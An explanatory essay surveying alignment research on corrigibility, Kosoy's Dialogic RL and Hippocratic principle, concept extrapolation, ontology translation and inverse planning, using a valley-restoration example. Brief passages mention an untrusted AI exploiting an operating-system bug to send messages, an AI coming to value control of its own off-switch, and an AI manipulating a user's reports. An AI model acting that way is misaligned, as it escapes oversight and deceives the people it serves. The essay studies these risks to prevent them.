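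A bound on dangerousness might also let developers use algorithms that nobody understands. The algorithm would attach a formal certificate to every action, proving that the action is safe enough, and a simple program would check the certificates. Developers would need to trust only the checker. They would need the regret bound only to show that the AI was also useful. An untrusted algorithm could still do harm by means other than its official outputs. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that exploits a bug in its operating system to send messages over the internet. Kosoy thinks another of her frameworks could prevent this, if the core agent has low dangerousness and is too weak to create something more powerful than itself.

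One reader of Kosoy's notes found the idea close or even identical to attainable utility preservation (AUP), which he had defended as a way of avoiding catastrophes. AUP penalizes an AI for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals. Draining the meadows would be penalized heavily, because a dry valley is useless for most of the things one can do with a wet one. Kosoy saw some similarity but said that the two are different kinds of thing, since a bound on dangerousness is a condition that any algorithm may or may not satisfy, while AUP is a particular adjustment to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action. She added that one could try to prove a regret bound for an AI trained with the AUP penalty, but that it would still be a very different condition. She also said that corrigibility was not her main reason for wanting the bound on dangerousness,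 which expresses the simple condition that running the AI should not make things worse than not running it.

### Certainty against every rebuttal

Kosoy conceded in the same exchange that this bound conflicts with debate, because the AI cannot be certain that no rebuttal would change the user's answer to a query, however well it predicts that answer.

Random sampling does not help here. Suppose the AI says that restocking is safe and tries 100 random rebuttals, none of which changes the user's mind. By the earlier calculation, it can be fairly sure that fewer than 5 per cent of rebuttals would. But the purpose of debate is to find the rare good objection, for example that the new plants carry a fungus, and this could be one text in a billion. The AI cannot try every rebuttal either, because a vocabulary of a thousand words allows 10³⁰⁰ different hundred-word texts.

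An AI that waited for this kind of certainty would follow the baseline forever, which would be safe but of no benefit to the user. Developers could settle for a guarantee that covers only the rebuttals a capable opponent is likely to find, but they would then be relying on the opponent's ability without proof of it. Or they could drop debate and hope that users notice misleading annotations unaided. Kosoy did not choose between these options. She called feasibility the main question about the bound and said there were arguments on both sides.

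### The Hippocratic principle

In March 2021 Kosoy proposed a similar requirement, the Hippocratic principle, which compares the AI with the user instead of with a fixed baseline. Judged in expectation by the user's own beliefs, an AI should not make things worse than they would be if the user handled them alone. To argue for the principle, Kosoy considers a user who can either run such an AI now or keep thinking about better designs. The user could do that thinking alone, so by the principle running the AI is at least as good.

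Formally, the AI and the user share one set of controls, such as a keyboard, and the AI decides at each step which of them acts. A "universe" is one complete possibility, including the user's habits and values, and the AI has a prior ζ over universes. Let T be an event that ends the experiment and V(T) the value of the situation at that point from the user's point of view. The principle requires, for every T, that

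E_ζ[(E_user[V(T)] − E_AI[V(T)])₊] ≤ ε,

where ε is a small number and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero.

Because of the plus sign, the AI cannot offset losses in one universe with gains in another. Suppose the AI thinks the user is equally likely to mean "untouched" or "native species" by "wild". Compared with how the user would have left the valley, a plan would leave it 0.1 worse under the first meaning and 0.3 better under the second. The plain average is an improvement of 0.1. The principle counts only the loss, so the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the plan fails if ε is 0.01.

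The formula averages over the AI's prior, so it again leaves out a user whom the AI cannot represent. Kosoy fills this gap by assuming that the AI has some reliable information about the user's behaviour and preferences. She thinks such an assumption is unavoidable. People want corrigible AI mainly because they expect their first attempt at alignment to contain mistakes, and a mistake that ruins alignment could ruin corrigibility too. The designers therefore have to say which part of the system they assume is free of mistakes. She argues that if the reliable information is merely incomplete, the AI will accept a modification. It could justify resisting only if it were highly confident that resistance was harmless, and reliable information about a useful modification would not support that conclusion.

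### Steering by the user's own forecast

Kosoy sketched a protocol called Hippocratic timeline-driven learning to show that an AI can satisfy the principle and still be useful. The user works on a task that either succeeds or fails, such as establishing native plants before invasive ones take over. At every moment the user reports a "timeline", which gives the probabilities of success and failure by each future date if the user carries on alone. The AI watches and learns to predict the user's actions and reports. If a report is false because someone has manipulated the user or hacked the channel, the protocol counts the task as failed.

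The AI could satisfy the principle by leaving everything to the user. To do better, it takes over for short periods and uses quantilization, considering only things the user might have done anyway and favouring those that should lead to a more hopeful report at the end of the period. If the user's own behaviour would lead to corruption with probability δ, choosing from the best fraction φ of that behaviour raises the probability to at most δ/φ, by the same arithmetic as for manipulative questions.

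In Byrnes's first summary of the protocol, the user is 99 per cent sure of eventual success, so a disastrous action can have a probability of at most 1 per cent. Kosoy called this about right but pointed out that people mostly want an AI's help with tasks they would probably fail at. Suppose the user has a 10 per cent chance of saving the valley and a 20 per cent chance of wrongly believing that it is saved. Then two thirds of the futures that end in a favourable report are failures, and an AI that selects for favourable reports would mostly select failures.

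The corrected version, in Byrnes's essay, relies on the chance of failing soon, because a user who expects to fail eventually may still be 99 per cent sure of not failing within the next hour. The AI draws five plans for that hour from its model of what the user might do, and carries out the one it expects to leave the user most optimistic. The chance that any of the five is disastrous is at most 5 per cent. This agrees with Kosoy's formula, where taking the best of five corresponds to φ = 1/5. Byrnes's example of a disaster is a game of Russian roulette, while Kosoy writes mainly about corrupted reports, but the same limit applies because both count as failure. Byrnes also notes that the AI's predictions will contain errors, and that the proof needs a limit on their size.

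In the valley, the periods might be weeks. The user reports a 10 per cent chance of eventual success and a 1 per cent chance of failing this week. Suppose a week under the AI's control carries the full 5 per cent risk of failure and, if no failure occurs, raises the user's estimate to 13 per cent. The overall chance of success is then 0.95 × 0.13 ≈ 12.4 per cent, which is better than 10. The improved report is probably genuine, because the user is unlikely to have been corrupted within a week. If the user still does not expect to fail soon, the AI can repeat this, and after three such weeks the chance of success is nearly 19 per cent.

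This requires the user to judge short-term risks well. If the real chance of failing this week is 6 per cent, the AI's week could carry a 30 per cent risk, and the chance of success would fall to 0.7 × 0.13, or about 9 per cent.

An undecided user causes a problem that Kosoy does not discuss. The user only has to report how likely success is, so the protocol includes no questions about what "wild" means. Suppose the user is 25 per cent sure that it means full of native species, and restocking has an 80 per cent chance of working. The reported chance of success is 0.25 × 0.8 = 20 per cent. If a conversation made the user 95 per cent sure of that meaning, the reported chance would rise to 76 per cent with no change in the valley. Quantilization makes such a conversation unlikely if the user would rarely have had it without the AI. Legitimate changes of mind already raised the question of whether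 this should count as corruption or progress.

Another commenter doubted that anyone should want the Hippocratic principle, because it seems to confine the AI to situations that people recognize as good, whereas chess programs win partly by making moves that people misjudge. Kosoy replied that an AI could repeatedly steer the game into positions that the user rates highly but would have needed luck to reach. It would play much better than the user, though worse than an unrestricted program, and she thought this might be good enough. The commenter also worried that an AI could pursue a plan of its own through a long series of harmless-looking steps. In the protocol, however, the AI optimizes each step only for what the user will report when the period ends, not for a distant goal. The commenter accepted this and observed that the protocol relies heavily on the user's estimates.

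It also relies on the AI's predictions, which Byrnes sees as the main difficulty. If the user is writing about a new idea, the AI can predict how the work will turn out only if it has already had the idea and thought it through. He argues that this takes an AI that sets itself goals while it thinks, and that such an AI might by default come to see control of its own off-switch as useful. Any proof that it predicts well would then have to address that danger directly. Kosoy replied that she agrees about the kind of thinking involved and is trying to formalize it. In her view, the danger appears in the mathematics as malign hypotheses in the AI's prior. She compared her approach to cryptography, where a proof covers every possible attack without listing them, as long as its assumptions hold. The comparison fairly describes her aim, but no such proof exists yet for an AI that could do what Byrnes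 describes.

### Kosoy's agenda since the dialogue

Kosoy says she starts with generous assumptions about people and then weakens them. Her early scheme required the user's most likely action to be the best one. She later required only that the user sometimes act well and never do anything irreversibly bad. The timeline protocol drops even those requirements, but the user's only part in the dialogue is to make one forecast repeatedly.

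Her next protocol is Physicalist Superimitation (previously called PreDCA). Her 2023 overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, describes it as a hypothesized way to learn the user's values reliably and act on them. The AI infers the user's goals from the time before it had any influence on them. The protocol does not rely on dialogue, since a question from the AI would itself be an influence and the answers could not serve as evidence.

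A more recent version is called computational superimitation, or COSI. One critic complained that very few people understand its assumptions well enough to question them, and hoped that Kosoy and her collaborator Alex Appel would not decide on their own that they had solved alignment and build a superintelligent AI. Kosoy, answering for herself and her research group, CORAL, said she hopes to see such an AI built on COSI or a successor, but only once the theory is much more developed and researchers have extensively validated the assumptions, partly by reducing them to a simple and intuitive core.

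Most of the recent work is mathematics that such a protocol might use. By April 2026 Kosoy had posted a thesis on regret in an infra-Bayesian version of a standard decision problem, a paper led by Appel on regret bounds for models that leave part of the world unspecified, and a study of learners that may give several answers at once. The first two are directly relevant to realizability, because they concern what an AI can achieve when none of its hypotheses describes the world completely. None of the three is about asking a user questions. In a later note under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy reports several parallel lines of research and more open problems than competent people to work on them. She does not appear to have withdrawn Dialogic RL, but she has published no proof that an AI could satisfy both of Dialogic RL's requirements, low regret and low dangerousness.

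## Arguments about whether questions can reveal a person's concepts

Even a complete proof for Dialogic RL would assume that the user's answers contain what the AI needs to know. This is true by definition in Kosoy's simplified game, because every query has a fixed value in every world. Outside the game the assumption is disputed, mostly by people who did not have her scheme in mind.

### How people extend a concept

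In February 2022 Robert Miles, drawing on conversations with Alex Flint and others, argued that an AI cannot learn from factual questions how a person would extend a concept to a very unfamiliar case. He was commenting on a research problem called eliciting latent knowledge, in which developers try to get an AI to report truthfully what it knows. In the standard example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. Its owners want a true answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" even when the AI's plan is too complicated for them to follow. Part of the approach's appeal is that the AI would have to learn only human concepts, and people could then judge its plans by their own values.

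Miles thinks that concepts and values cannot be separated in this way once the situation is strange enough. People revise their concepts in such situations, and what they care about affects how they revise them. An AI can learn people's current concepts from true answers to value-neutral questions, but not the values that will guide the revision.

*Implications of automated ontology identification* develops the argument and gives an example. At a paragliding event, people needed to distinguish licensed from unlicensed pilots, for legal and practical reasons. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. Whether the visitor held a licence was still a matter of fact, but people could sensibly classify the visitor in several ways, and they chose according to their goals. Organizers worried about accidents might have grouped the visitor with the licensed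 pilots, and organizers worried about liability with the unlicensed ones. A complete record of who had held a licence at earlier events would not have settled which grouping to use.

In a more troubling case from the discussion under the article, a surgical robot finds a plan that would turn a pet dog into its mirror image. Every organ would be sound, but the dog would starve because its molecules would have the opposite handedness to those in all the food on Earth. An owner who had never heard of molecular handedness would look at the dog after the operation and call it healthy. Moving or rotating the dog does it no harm, and nobody would mind a mirror-imaged diamond. The robot has to know what the owner values in a dog to know which transformations stretch "healthy" too far.

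### From one new case to all of them

The same article tries to turn this into a formal puzzle. Let C be a set of cases in which some question has a true yes-or-no answer, and let E be the easy cases, which people can label without error. One program, the predictor, forecasts what the sensors will show. Another, the reporter, reads the predictor's intermediate calculations and answers the question. Let B be the set of cases in which the reporter answers yes. The developers want B to have two properties:

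- B is *conservative* if the true answer is yes in every case it contains. The reporter may wrongly answer no, but never wrongly yes.
- B is *helpful* relative to E if it contains at least one case outside E.

Suppose the developers have a method that always finds a reporter with both properties. Every yes outside E is then correct, so they can add those cases to E and run the method again on the larger set. The union of the old B and the new one is still conservative, because neither contains a wrong yes. If the developers can always find a predictor whose calculations are good enough for the next round, the process stops only when E = C, when the reporters together answer every case correctly. But the labels contained no information about anyone's values, so if the strange cases in C depend on values, it is unclear where that information came from.

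The article presents this as a puzzle and says it has not found a contradiction. It also does not prove that the process ever reaches the end, and a process can make progress in every round without reaching it. For example, if the first round let a reporter answer questions about a valley one degree warmer than today's, and each later round added half as much warming as the round before, the reporter would never be able to answer questions about a valley two or more degrees warmer.

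One commenter found what looks like the main flaw. The set C starts with only cases that have a clear answer, so it should not include a plan that grinds the diamond to dust. But the puzzle works only if C includes cases where the meaning of the question is in doubt, since only those depend on values. Another commenter pointed out that the reporter could leave unclear cases unanswered. A planner that wants nobody to burn in a volcano can aim for a future in which plainly nobody does, without deciding for every arrangement of molecules whether it counts as a person. The reply was that recognizing an unclear case already takes knowledge of values, as the dog example shows. A third commenter thought some extensions must be safe regardless, such as the logical consequences of cases people have already labelled, and expected the process to settle on a set smaller than C.

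These objections resolve most of the paradox, but they do not apply to Miles's narrower claim about concepts that are still unsettled, such as "wild."

### Asking what the concept is for

Miles's argument applies to an AI that asks only factual questions. In Dialogic RL, the AI can also ask what an outcome is worth.

Suppose plant breeders develop a modified version of the valley's native flowers that the invasive plants cannot crowd out. Would a valley planted with them be full of native species? Even if the user classified a thousand existing meadows, this would not help the AI answer, because none of them contains such flowers. Asking why the user wants native species would help. If the reason is that local insects feed on them, the new flowers count as long as the insects can eat them. If the user wants unaltered descendants of the plants that have always grown there, the new flowers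 do not count. In this case, the dialogue provides the information that Miles says is missing.

The dog example is harder. If the robot asks how good the operation would be, the owner gives a high number because the owner does not know about the food. The robot should instead ask how good it would be for the dog to starve within weeks, since the robot knows this will happen and the owner knows how bad it is. But the operation has thousands of other consequences, and picking out the one worth mentioning again takes some knowledge of what the owner values. This is circular, but not necessarily a problem, because the robot could begin by asking what matters about the dog in general, learn that it should eat, play and recognize the family, and then check each of these against its forecast. A rough idea of the owner's values may be enough for the robot to find a question that teaches it more about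 them.

Dialogue is less useful when the user has never had a reason to choose between the insects and the plants' ancestry. Such a user might honestly answer "50 per cent" to each. The AI would then know as much as the user, but neither would know how to classify the new flowers.

### Several heirs to one concept

Stuart Armstrong's work bears on when an AI should ask such questions. He calls the breakdown of the concepts behind a goal "model splintering", and extending those concepts past the breakdown "concept extrapolation". In the AXRP interview he says that some concepts have a single successor. For example, energy after relativity is not quite the same concept as energy before it, but clearly continues it. Temperature has two successors: the physicist's quantity, defined as the derivative of energy with respect to entropy, and the human experience of feeling hot or cold.

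The two heirs of "cold", temperature and how cold something feels, don't always match. On a winter morning, an iron bench and a wooden one may have the same temperature, but the iron one feels much colder. Someone choosing a seat cares about how cold it feels, while someone storing vaccines cares about temperature. Physics alone doesn't determine which is the real meaning of "cold". Armstrong warns that physics may even be a misleading guide, because its concepts usually seem to have one clear heir, perhaps only because scientists dropped the others.

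Armstrong detects a break by comparing models. For example, the ideal gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature, while a newer model describes atoms bouncing around. The AI can translate between the two and compare their predictions. If the predictions match exactly, the new model only refines the old one, and the old concepts carry over. If the gas contains several kinds of atom, the predictions may match only roughly. In that case the old model contained errors, and a goal stated in its terms may need attention. De Blanc adjusted his translation to make such mismatches as small as possible. Armstrong's comparison also lets an AI treat a mismatch as a reason to stop and ask.

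The AI also needs a short list of candidates to ask about. Armstrong gives the example of images that show either two zeros, one above the other, labelled "zero", or two ones, labelled "one". A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. A computer could use any of hundreds, since each piece of curve is enough to tell the images apart. If the computer then sees many unlabelled images with a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom digits can differ, and it can treat them as the two candidates. Similarly, the breeders' new variety separates food for insects from unaltered descent, so the valley AI can ask about those two reasons without listing every possible reason for liking native flowers.

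Armstrong is hopeful about some of the harder cases too. If developers train an AI on videos of happy people, the hypothesis that best fits the data is that they want more such videos. But he believes the hypothesis that "they want actual people to be happy" ranks close behind, far ahead of any about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. The AI could then ask a single question to find out whether the developers want happy people or just videos of them. Armstrong says he has not proved this. His formalism is general enough to produce toy examples in which extrapolation succeeds and others in which it fails, so he considers the matter more experimental than theoretical.

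Armstrong's favourite moral example is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women. This contradicts what the writers intended, but he sees a fairly direct path from one to the other and counts it as a successful extrapolation. The example is awkward for dialogue because, if an AI had asked the signers in 1776 whether the phrase gave women the vote, most would presumably have said no. An AI that took this answer as the phrase's final meaning would have worked against the later extension. It could have done better by asking what made men equal and whether the same was true of women, but it would then have been helping to change the signers' concept of equality.

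### Planning in the user's terms

For Jessica Taylor, who sketched a "value-learning sovereign", translating between ontologies is a problem of its own. A sovereign is an AI that acts on its own judgement of what is good instead of carrying out orders. Taylor's version watches a person and infers their ontology, their utility function, and the way they turn both into behaviour, including their mistakes. In her formal version, an ontology includes not only the possible states of the world but also the probabilities of the starting states, a rule for how actions change the state, and a rule for what an agent observes in each state. The AI could then plan in one of three ways:

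- It could imitate the person.
- It could search for the plan that looks best in the person's ontology.
- It could translate the utility function into its own ontology and search for the best plan there.

Only the last option makes full use of what the AI knows, and it depends on the translation, which Taylor calls ontology identification. *The Pointers Problem* also separates extracting human values from translating them. Even if human values were extracted exactly, they would be expressed in a different ontology from the AI's.

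Taylor was pessimistic about the translation because it has to handle abstract concepts such as autonomy, which may not help with prediction and so may have no counterpart in the AI's model. It also has to be right in almost every case, because the AI searches for the future that looks best. If one future in a million is terrible but the translation makes it look wonderful, an AI that compares ten million futures will find about ten of these and probably choose one.

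The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that imitation and planning in the person's ontology work well only if the person can build a world model as good as the AI's. Suppose a spray would kill the invasive plants in the valley but also a soil fungus that the native orchids depend on. The user has never heard of the fungus. In the user's ontology, spraying leads to a valley worth 0.8 and weeding by hand to one worth 0.6. An AI that plans in this ontology will spray, even if it knows that the orchids will be gone in three years and that the user would rate the result at 0.2. Christiano added that if people did have equally good world models, value learning would be more or less solved at the level of detail Taylor was discussing.

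He also questioned whether translation deserved separate study. He argued that any credible way of inferring goals from behaviour would have to deal with differences in ontology along the way, and that solving the translation problem would not help with inferring goals. Taylor mostly agreed, but she thought translation was still worth working on because easy versions of it could be useful for AIs with concrete physical tasks, and because she saw few promising ways to attack goal inference directly. However, she said that since writing the sketch she had moved towards approaches that avoid translation. The most promising seemed to be a variant of planning in the person's ontology that uses the AI's predictions but not its internal representation.

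In the valley example, this variant would have the AI forecast what the user will see, including the missing orchids, and then evaluate the forecast in the user's terms. The AI would compare 0.2 with 0.6 and choose to weed by hand. This works because the damage shows up in something the user already has a concept for. If the spray killed only the fungus, the user would find nothing to object to in the forecast, even if they would have cared about the fungus after learning of it. A dialogue could do more, because the AI could first explain what the fungus is. But the user would then have to decide whether fungi are part of what makes a valley wild, which is Miles's problem again.

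Christiano was more sceptical still about using a person's behaviour to infer what they really want. He suspected that this problem has no well-defined answer, even with unlimited data and computing power, and he advised against any approach that depends on solving it.

### Answers that people construct

Psychologists have a related worry, that the preference a person states may depend on how the question is asked. In experiments published from 1971 onwards, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a modest prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. This pattern, known as preference reversal, also appeared when they repeated the experiment with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. Slovic came to think that people often construct a preference when asked for it,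 and that the form of the question affects what they construct. Someone naming a price, for instance, may start from the size of the prize and adjust too little for the odds.

A user could do the same with plans for the valley. Suppose plan A has a 90 per cent chance of restoring 10 meadows, and plan B a 10 per cent chance of restoring 90, so each restores 9 on average. The user chooses A over B but would donate $40 to A and $60 to B. An AI would then carry out A if it asked the user to choose, but B if it asked how much they would donate. It cannot accept both answers as they stand, because a swindler could then sell the user B for $60, let them swap it for A, and buy A back for $40, making $20 each time.

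Kosoy's view that any equally plausible reading of incoherent beliefs will do is reasonable with these numbers, because both plans restore the same number of meadows on average and the user has little reason to complain about either. But suppose B would restore only 70 meadows if it worked, for an average of 7, and the user still named the higher amount for B. The AI that asks for amounts would then pick B, which restores two fewer meadows on average than the other plan and which the user would reject in a direct choice. Most of Kosoy's queries ask for numbers, so they may be prone to this bias. Her rule for contradictory answers would help only if the AI asks in more than one form, because otherwise no contradiction appears.

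Armstrong has proposed keeping track of where each answer came from. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* describes his "partial preferences", which are simple statements that one thing is better than another, each attached to the mental model the person was using at the time. The AI sorts them into levels and combines them from the top down, updating its procedure after each level, until it has a utility function over whole histories of the world. The user's choice of plan A would be attached to a picture of the odds, and the $60 answer to a picture of ninety meadows in flower. If the user also believes that plans should be judged by the average number of meadows restored, this higher-level preference could settle the conflict, though the user may have constructed it on the spot too.

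Some of the doubt may come from fuzziness in the concept rather than from ignorance. A participant in one online discussion of value learning distinguished ordinary uncertainty from a concept's known fuzziness, which would remain even for someone who knew everything about the universe, logic and human brains. If "wild" is fuzzy in this sense, an AI can draw the boundary anywhere within the fuzzy region without making a mistake, and Kosoy's tolerance is the right attitude.

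### The case for conversation

Some philosophers and computer scientists think these difficulties are a reason for more conversation. In *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2024) argues that robust value alignment requires linguistic communication. He traces misalignment to asymmetric information, where one party knows something the other does not. He also compares the fixed objective functions of current machine learning with the rigidity of symbolic AI, an older approach whose failures he thinks are instructive.

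LaCroix first draws evidence from parents, who have always produced agents of human-level intelligence whose values may differ from their own and whom they cannot fully control. Parents pass on norms and goals largely by talking. LaCroix argues that simple signals are enough to coordinate simple interests, but complex interests need a language whose parts combine. A user telling an AI which of five plant groups to protect, in which of four parts of the valley and in which of three seasons, would need 60 signals if every combination had its own, but only 12 if the signals were words that could be combined. LaCroix also cites work suggesting that people need richer language when they have less common ground. If that holds for machines, a user may have to explain "wild" to an AI in more detail than to a neighbour.

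The human evidence shows that language helps align values, but it is weaker support for the claim that language is necessary. Parents and children also have similar bodies and feelings and spend years together, so it is unclear how much of their alignment comes from talking. LaCroix allows for this by offering a weaker claim, that linguistic communication is highly valuable for aligning values, and his arguments make this plausible. Neither claim implies that conversation is sufficient, since an AI could discuss the valley fluently and still misunderstand "wild". LaCroix is concerned with how agents align their values, and his argument does not require Kosoy's stronger suggestion that only agents with language have well-defined values.

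Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues are more specific about the kind of conversation. In one of their examples, an AI assistant offers a choice of beach holidays in Dubai or Miami. The user prefers Miami and, when the assistant asks why, mentions reports of unethical labour practices in Dubai. The assistant learns something from this reason about every resort it might suggest later, whereas it would have learned only about these two from the choice alone. By asking why, it got the kind of information that Miles thought factual questions leave out.

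They want such dialogues to follow formal rules. Two arguments attack each other if their conclusions conflict, and an attack succeeds unless the speakers rank the attacking argument below its target. The user can be asked to defend that ranking too. Ideally, a dialogue would establish a claim if and only if the claim follows, by the logic in use, from the participants' initial beliefs. Toward this ideal, the participants use lists of critical questions, such as whether the facts are as stated or whether the action would harm some other value. The standard list for arguments about what to do has sixteen questions.

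Most formal work deals with persuasion, which Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues describe as a zero-sum contest and consider unsuitable for this purpose. They prefer joint inquiry, in which the participants build arguments together and may attack their own. For example, an AI that had proposed restocking the valley would itself point out that the bare soil might wash away before the new plants take root. If Slovic is right, the difference matters because a persuasive AI would help the user construct whichever preference it was arguing for.

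In Kosoy's version of debate, the AI also argues against itself, but as a safeguard in case its explanation is misleading. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues rule out that danger by assuming that the participants are honest and say everything relevant that the rules allow, an assumption they consider reasonable given the shared aim. Even an honest AI would influence the user somewhat through its choice of questions. If there is time for only four of the sixteen, it can choose them in 1,820 ways, and different selections could easily leave an undecided user with different views.

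### Concepts that an AI may already have

Even a good answer doesn't help an AI that cannot represent what the user means. The alignment researcher John Wentworth expects that a powerful AI usually could. His natural abstraction hypothesis, as he explains it in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, says that most human concepts can be translated faithfully into the AI's own terms, and that the translation is not extremely long.

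The length matters for dialogue because if it took a million yes-or-no choices to specify "wild" in the AI's terms, no user could answer enough questions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to Wentworth, holds the opposite view, that an AI's concepts will be fundamentally alien. Wentworth gives this view a probability of about 10 to 20 per cent. If it is correct, he writes, an AI could not robustly follow instructions, because it could not represent what the words mean. He would then find a 99 per cent probability of doom reasonable. He also has little confidence that current training methods can point an AI at a chosen goal, even if the AI has a suitable concept of that goal.

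The first comment under the article, apparently by Yudkowsky himself, gives a different account of which concepts an AI would share with humans. An AI may well have a concept of electrons that matches the human one. The mismatch should grow for concepts to do with action, and become much larger for what the comment calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, an AI for which nothing is an effort might have no category for "easy to understand". The comment classes human values as heavily reflective. On this view, an AI might easily share the user's concept of a native orchid but not the concept of wildness that makes the user want orchids in the valley.

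Another commenter answered that an AI which has to predict people will need to represent their values, because people act on them. The commenter compared this to predicting students' mistakes in a maths problem, which is easier for someone who knows the right answer. A critic replied that people's stated values do not form a coherent system that extends to circumstances very unlike their own, so there may be no right answer for the AI to represent.

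Even people who share the same concepts can use one word for several of them. The same discussion describes a couple with a Catholic annulment and a civil divorce. A priest might say they were never married, while most other people would say they were. Both sides know all the facts and understand each other, but they give different weight to religion and law. "Wild" seems to work the same way. An AI could have exact counterparts of "free of human intent", "free of human effect" and "full of native species", and still have to ask its user which one to protect.

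## Simulations of agents that meet unfamiliar concepts

Cases such as the mirror-imaged dog show how a learner could misread a person's concepts, but not whether an actual algorithm would do so or what would correct it. Some researchers study these questions in small artificial worlds where the learner and the teacher start with different concepts. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes that the person understands bike lanes might conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them, when more likely they have not noticed the lane.

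### Planning with a simplified picture

Rane and colleagues build on a psychological theory called value-guided construal. A construal is a simplified picture of a situation. People have limited attention, so they leave out details and then plan sensibly with what remains. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the learner assumes that the person plans with the real rules of the world, T, which give the probabilities of each action's results. Rane and colleagues let the person plan with a different set of rules, T̃. After watching a series of actions ζ, their learner estimates the reward function R and the rules T̃ together:

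P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃).

The first factor on the right is the probability that a person with those wishes and that picture would act this way, and the second is the prior probability of that combination. An ordinary learner does the same calculation but assumes that T̃ equals T.

In their main example, Alice wants coffee and can go to a bakery or a fast-food restaurant. Sometimes the bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by cutting through an unlocked building. Suppose a learner watches her in three towns. In the first, the bakery is on the street, and she goes there. In the other two it is in a courtyard, and she goes to the restaurant. Suppose also that she picks her favourite 90 per cent of the time when both places seem reachable, and otherwise goes to the one that does:

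| Alice's favourite | Does she know the buildings are unlocked? | Probability of her three choices |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| Restaurant | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Bakery | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Restaurant | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

An ordinary learner considers only the first two rows and becomes 90 per cent sure that Alice prefers the restaurant. A learner that starts with equal probabilities for all four rows becomes 83 per cent sure that she prefers the bakery.

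The second learner needs the first town to get this right. From the two courtyard towns alone, it would give the bakery a probability of only 36 per cent. If it could ask Alice whether she knew about the unlocked buildings, and she said no, the probability would rise to 50 per cent. The learner would then know that her choices were no evidence of her taste, and that it should ask her about her taste too.

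Rane and colleagues also give a theoretical limit on the harm from ignoring construals. Let v₁ be the value, on the real task, of the policy learned by allowing for the person's picture, and v₂ the value of the policy learned without it. Then

|v₁ − v₂| ≤ γR_max / (1 − γ)² × D,

where γ is the discount factor, R_max is the size of the largest reward, and D is the largest total difference between the real probabilities of an action's results and the ones the person assumes. They conclude that the risk grows rapidly with each of these. However, an upper limit does not show that a large loss ever happens. If someone thinks an open door is locked, D is 2. With a γ of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is then 180, although no two policies can differ by more than 20. The formula is informative here only if D is below about 0.22, so the evidence for large errors has to come from the simulations.

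The simulations use mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Square blocks stand in the way, and some have light-blue notches that a walker can pass through. The simulated walkers differ in which goal they prefer and in whether they understand notches. In the hardest case, the walker prefers pink but does not understand notches, so it reaches pink in only one of three mazes. The joint learner correctly inferred that this walker preferred pink, while the ordinary learner confidently inferred yellow. In the two cases where the walker understood notches, the learners did about equally well.

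Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people. In three of the four cases, 98 or 99 per cent of them identified the walker's favourite goal, and in the hardest case 70 per cent did. Their judgements correlated at 0.97 with the joint learner's and 0.76 with the ordinary learner's, but each correlation is based on only four cases, so the comparison is weak. Rane and colleagues also told participants that some walkers might not be paying attention to notches, and asked whether the walker had realized that notches could be walked through. The study therefore shows that most people can use this explanation once someone has suggested it, but not that they would think of it themselves.

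The programmers had also suggested it to the joint learner, by giving the learner the two possible pictures. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple, hard-coded model would not be enough in real settings, which have far more features. A long enough list of pictures would bring back Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, that almost any wishes can explain the same behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts their result and proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known, so that the learner can learn how wishes and actions are related.

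### Inferring what a person overlooks

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to driving in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*. Their simulated driver chooses which objects to attend to by weighing the quality of the resulting plan against the number of objects to keep in mind. The driver may also be biased towards or against noticing a certain kind of object. Someone who learned to drive in southern California, for instance, may tend to ignore ice. In the simulation, a driver with a strong bias against noticing ice takes a short route across it, where the car slips sideways 40 per cent of the time and may slide into a parked car.

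Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases, recorded 125 trips by each, and estimated the biases from the trips. The estimates were better for traffic cones, which lost a driver 10 points when hit, than for parked cars, which lost 100. When a mistake would lose many points, the benefit of a good plan outweighs the bias, and the driver pays attention anyway. The most dangerous biases may therefore be the hardest to find by observation. The learner in this study knows what the driver wants and has to infer only what the driver overlooks.

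Other researchers have tried to avoid fixing the list of explanations in advance. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model writes the hypotheses and a planning algorithm helps weigh them. In one test, the system had to work out a colleague's taste in food from her actions. It wrote 20 hypotheses and gave the two true ones a combined probability of 0.371. A language model without the planning step gave them 0.047, less than the 0.1 they would have had if all 20 were equally likely. The system in *AutoToM* (2025) also chooses which mental states, such as beliefs or goals, it needs to explain someone's actions, and revises that choice as it goes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an approach in which the learner infers both what a person wants and how much effort it takes them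 to pay attention.

### Asking about what the user took for granted

A user's instructions can also be incomplete when the user and the AI understand the task differently. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist does not know about the metro and expects to cross the river and walk through the city centre. If they are looking forward to the river, they have no reason to mention it, because they think every route crosses it.

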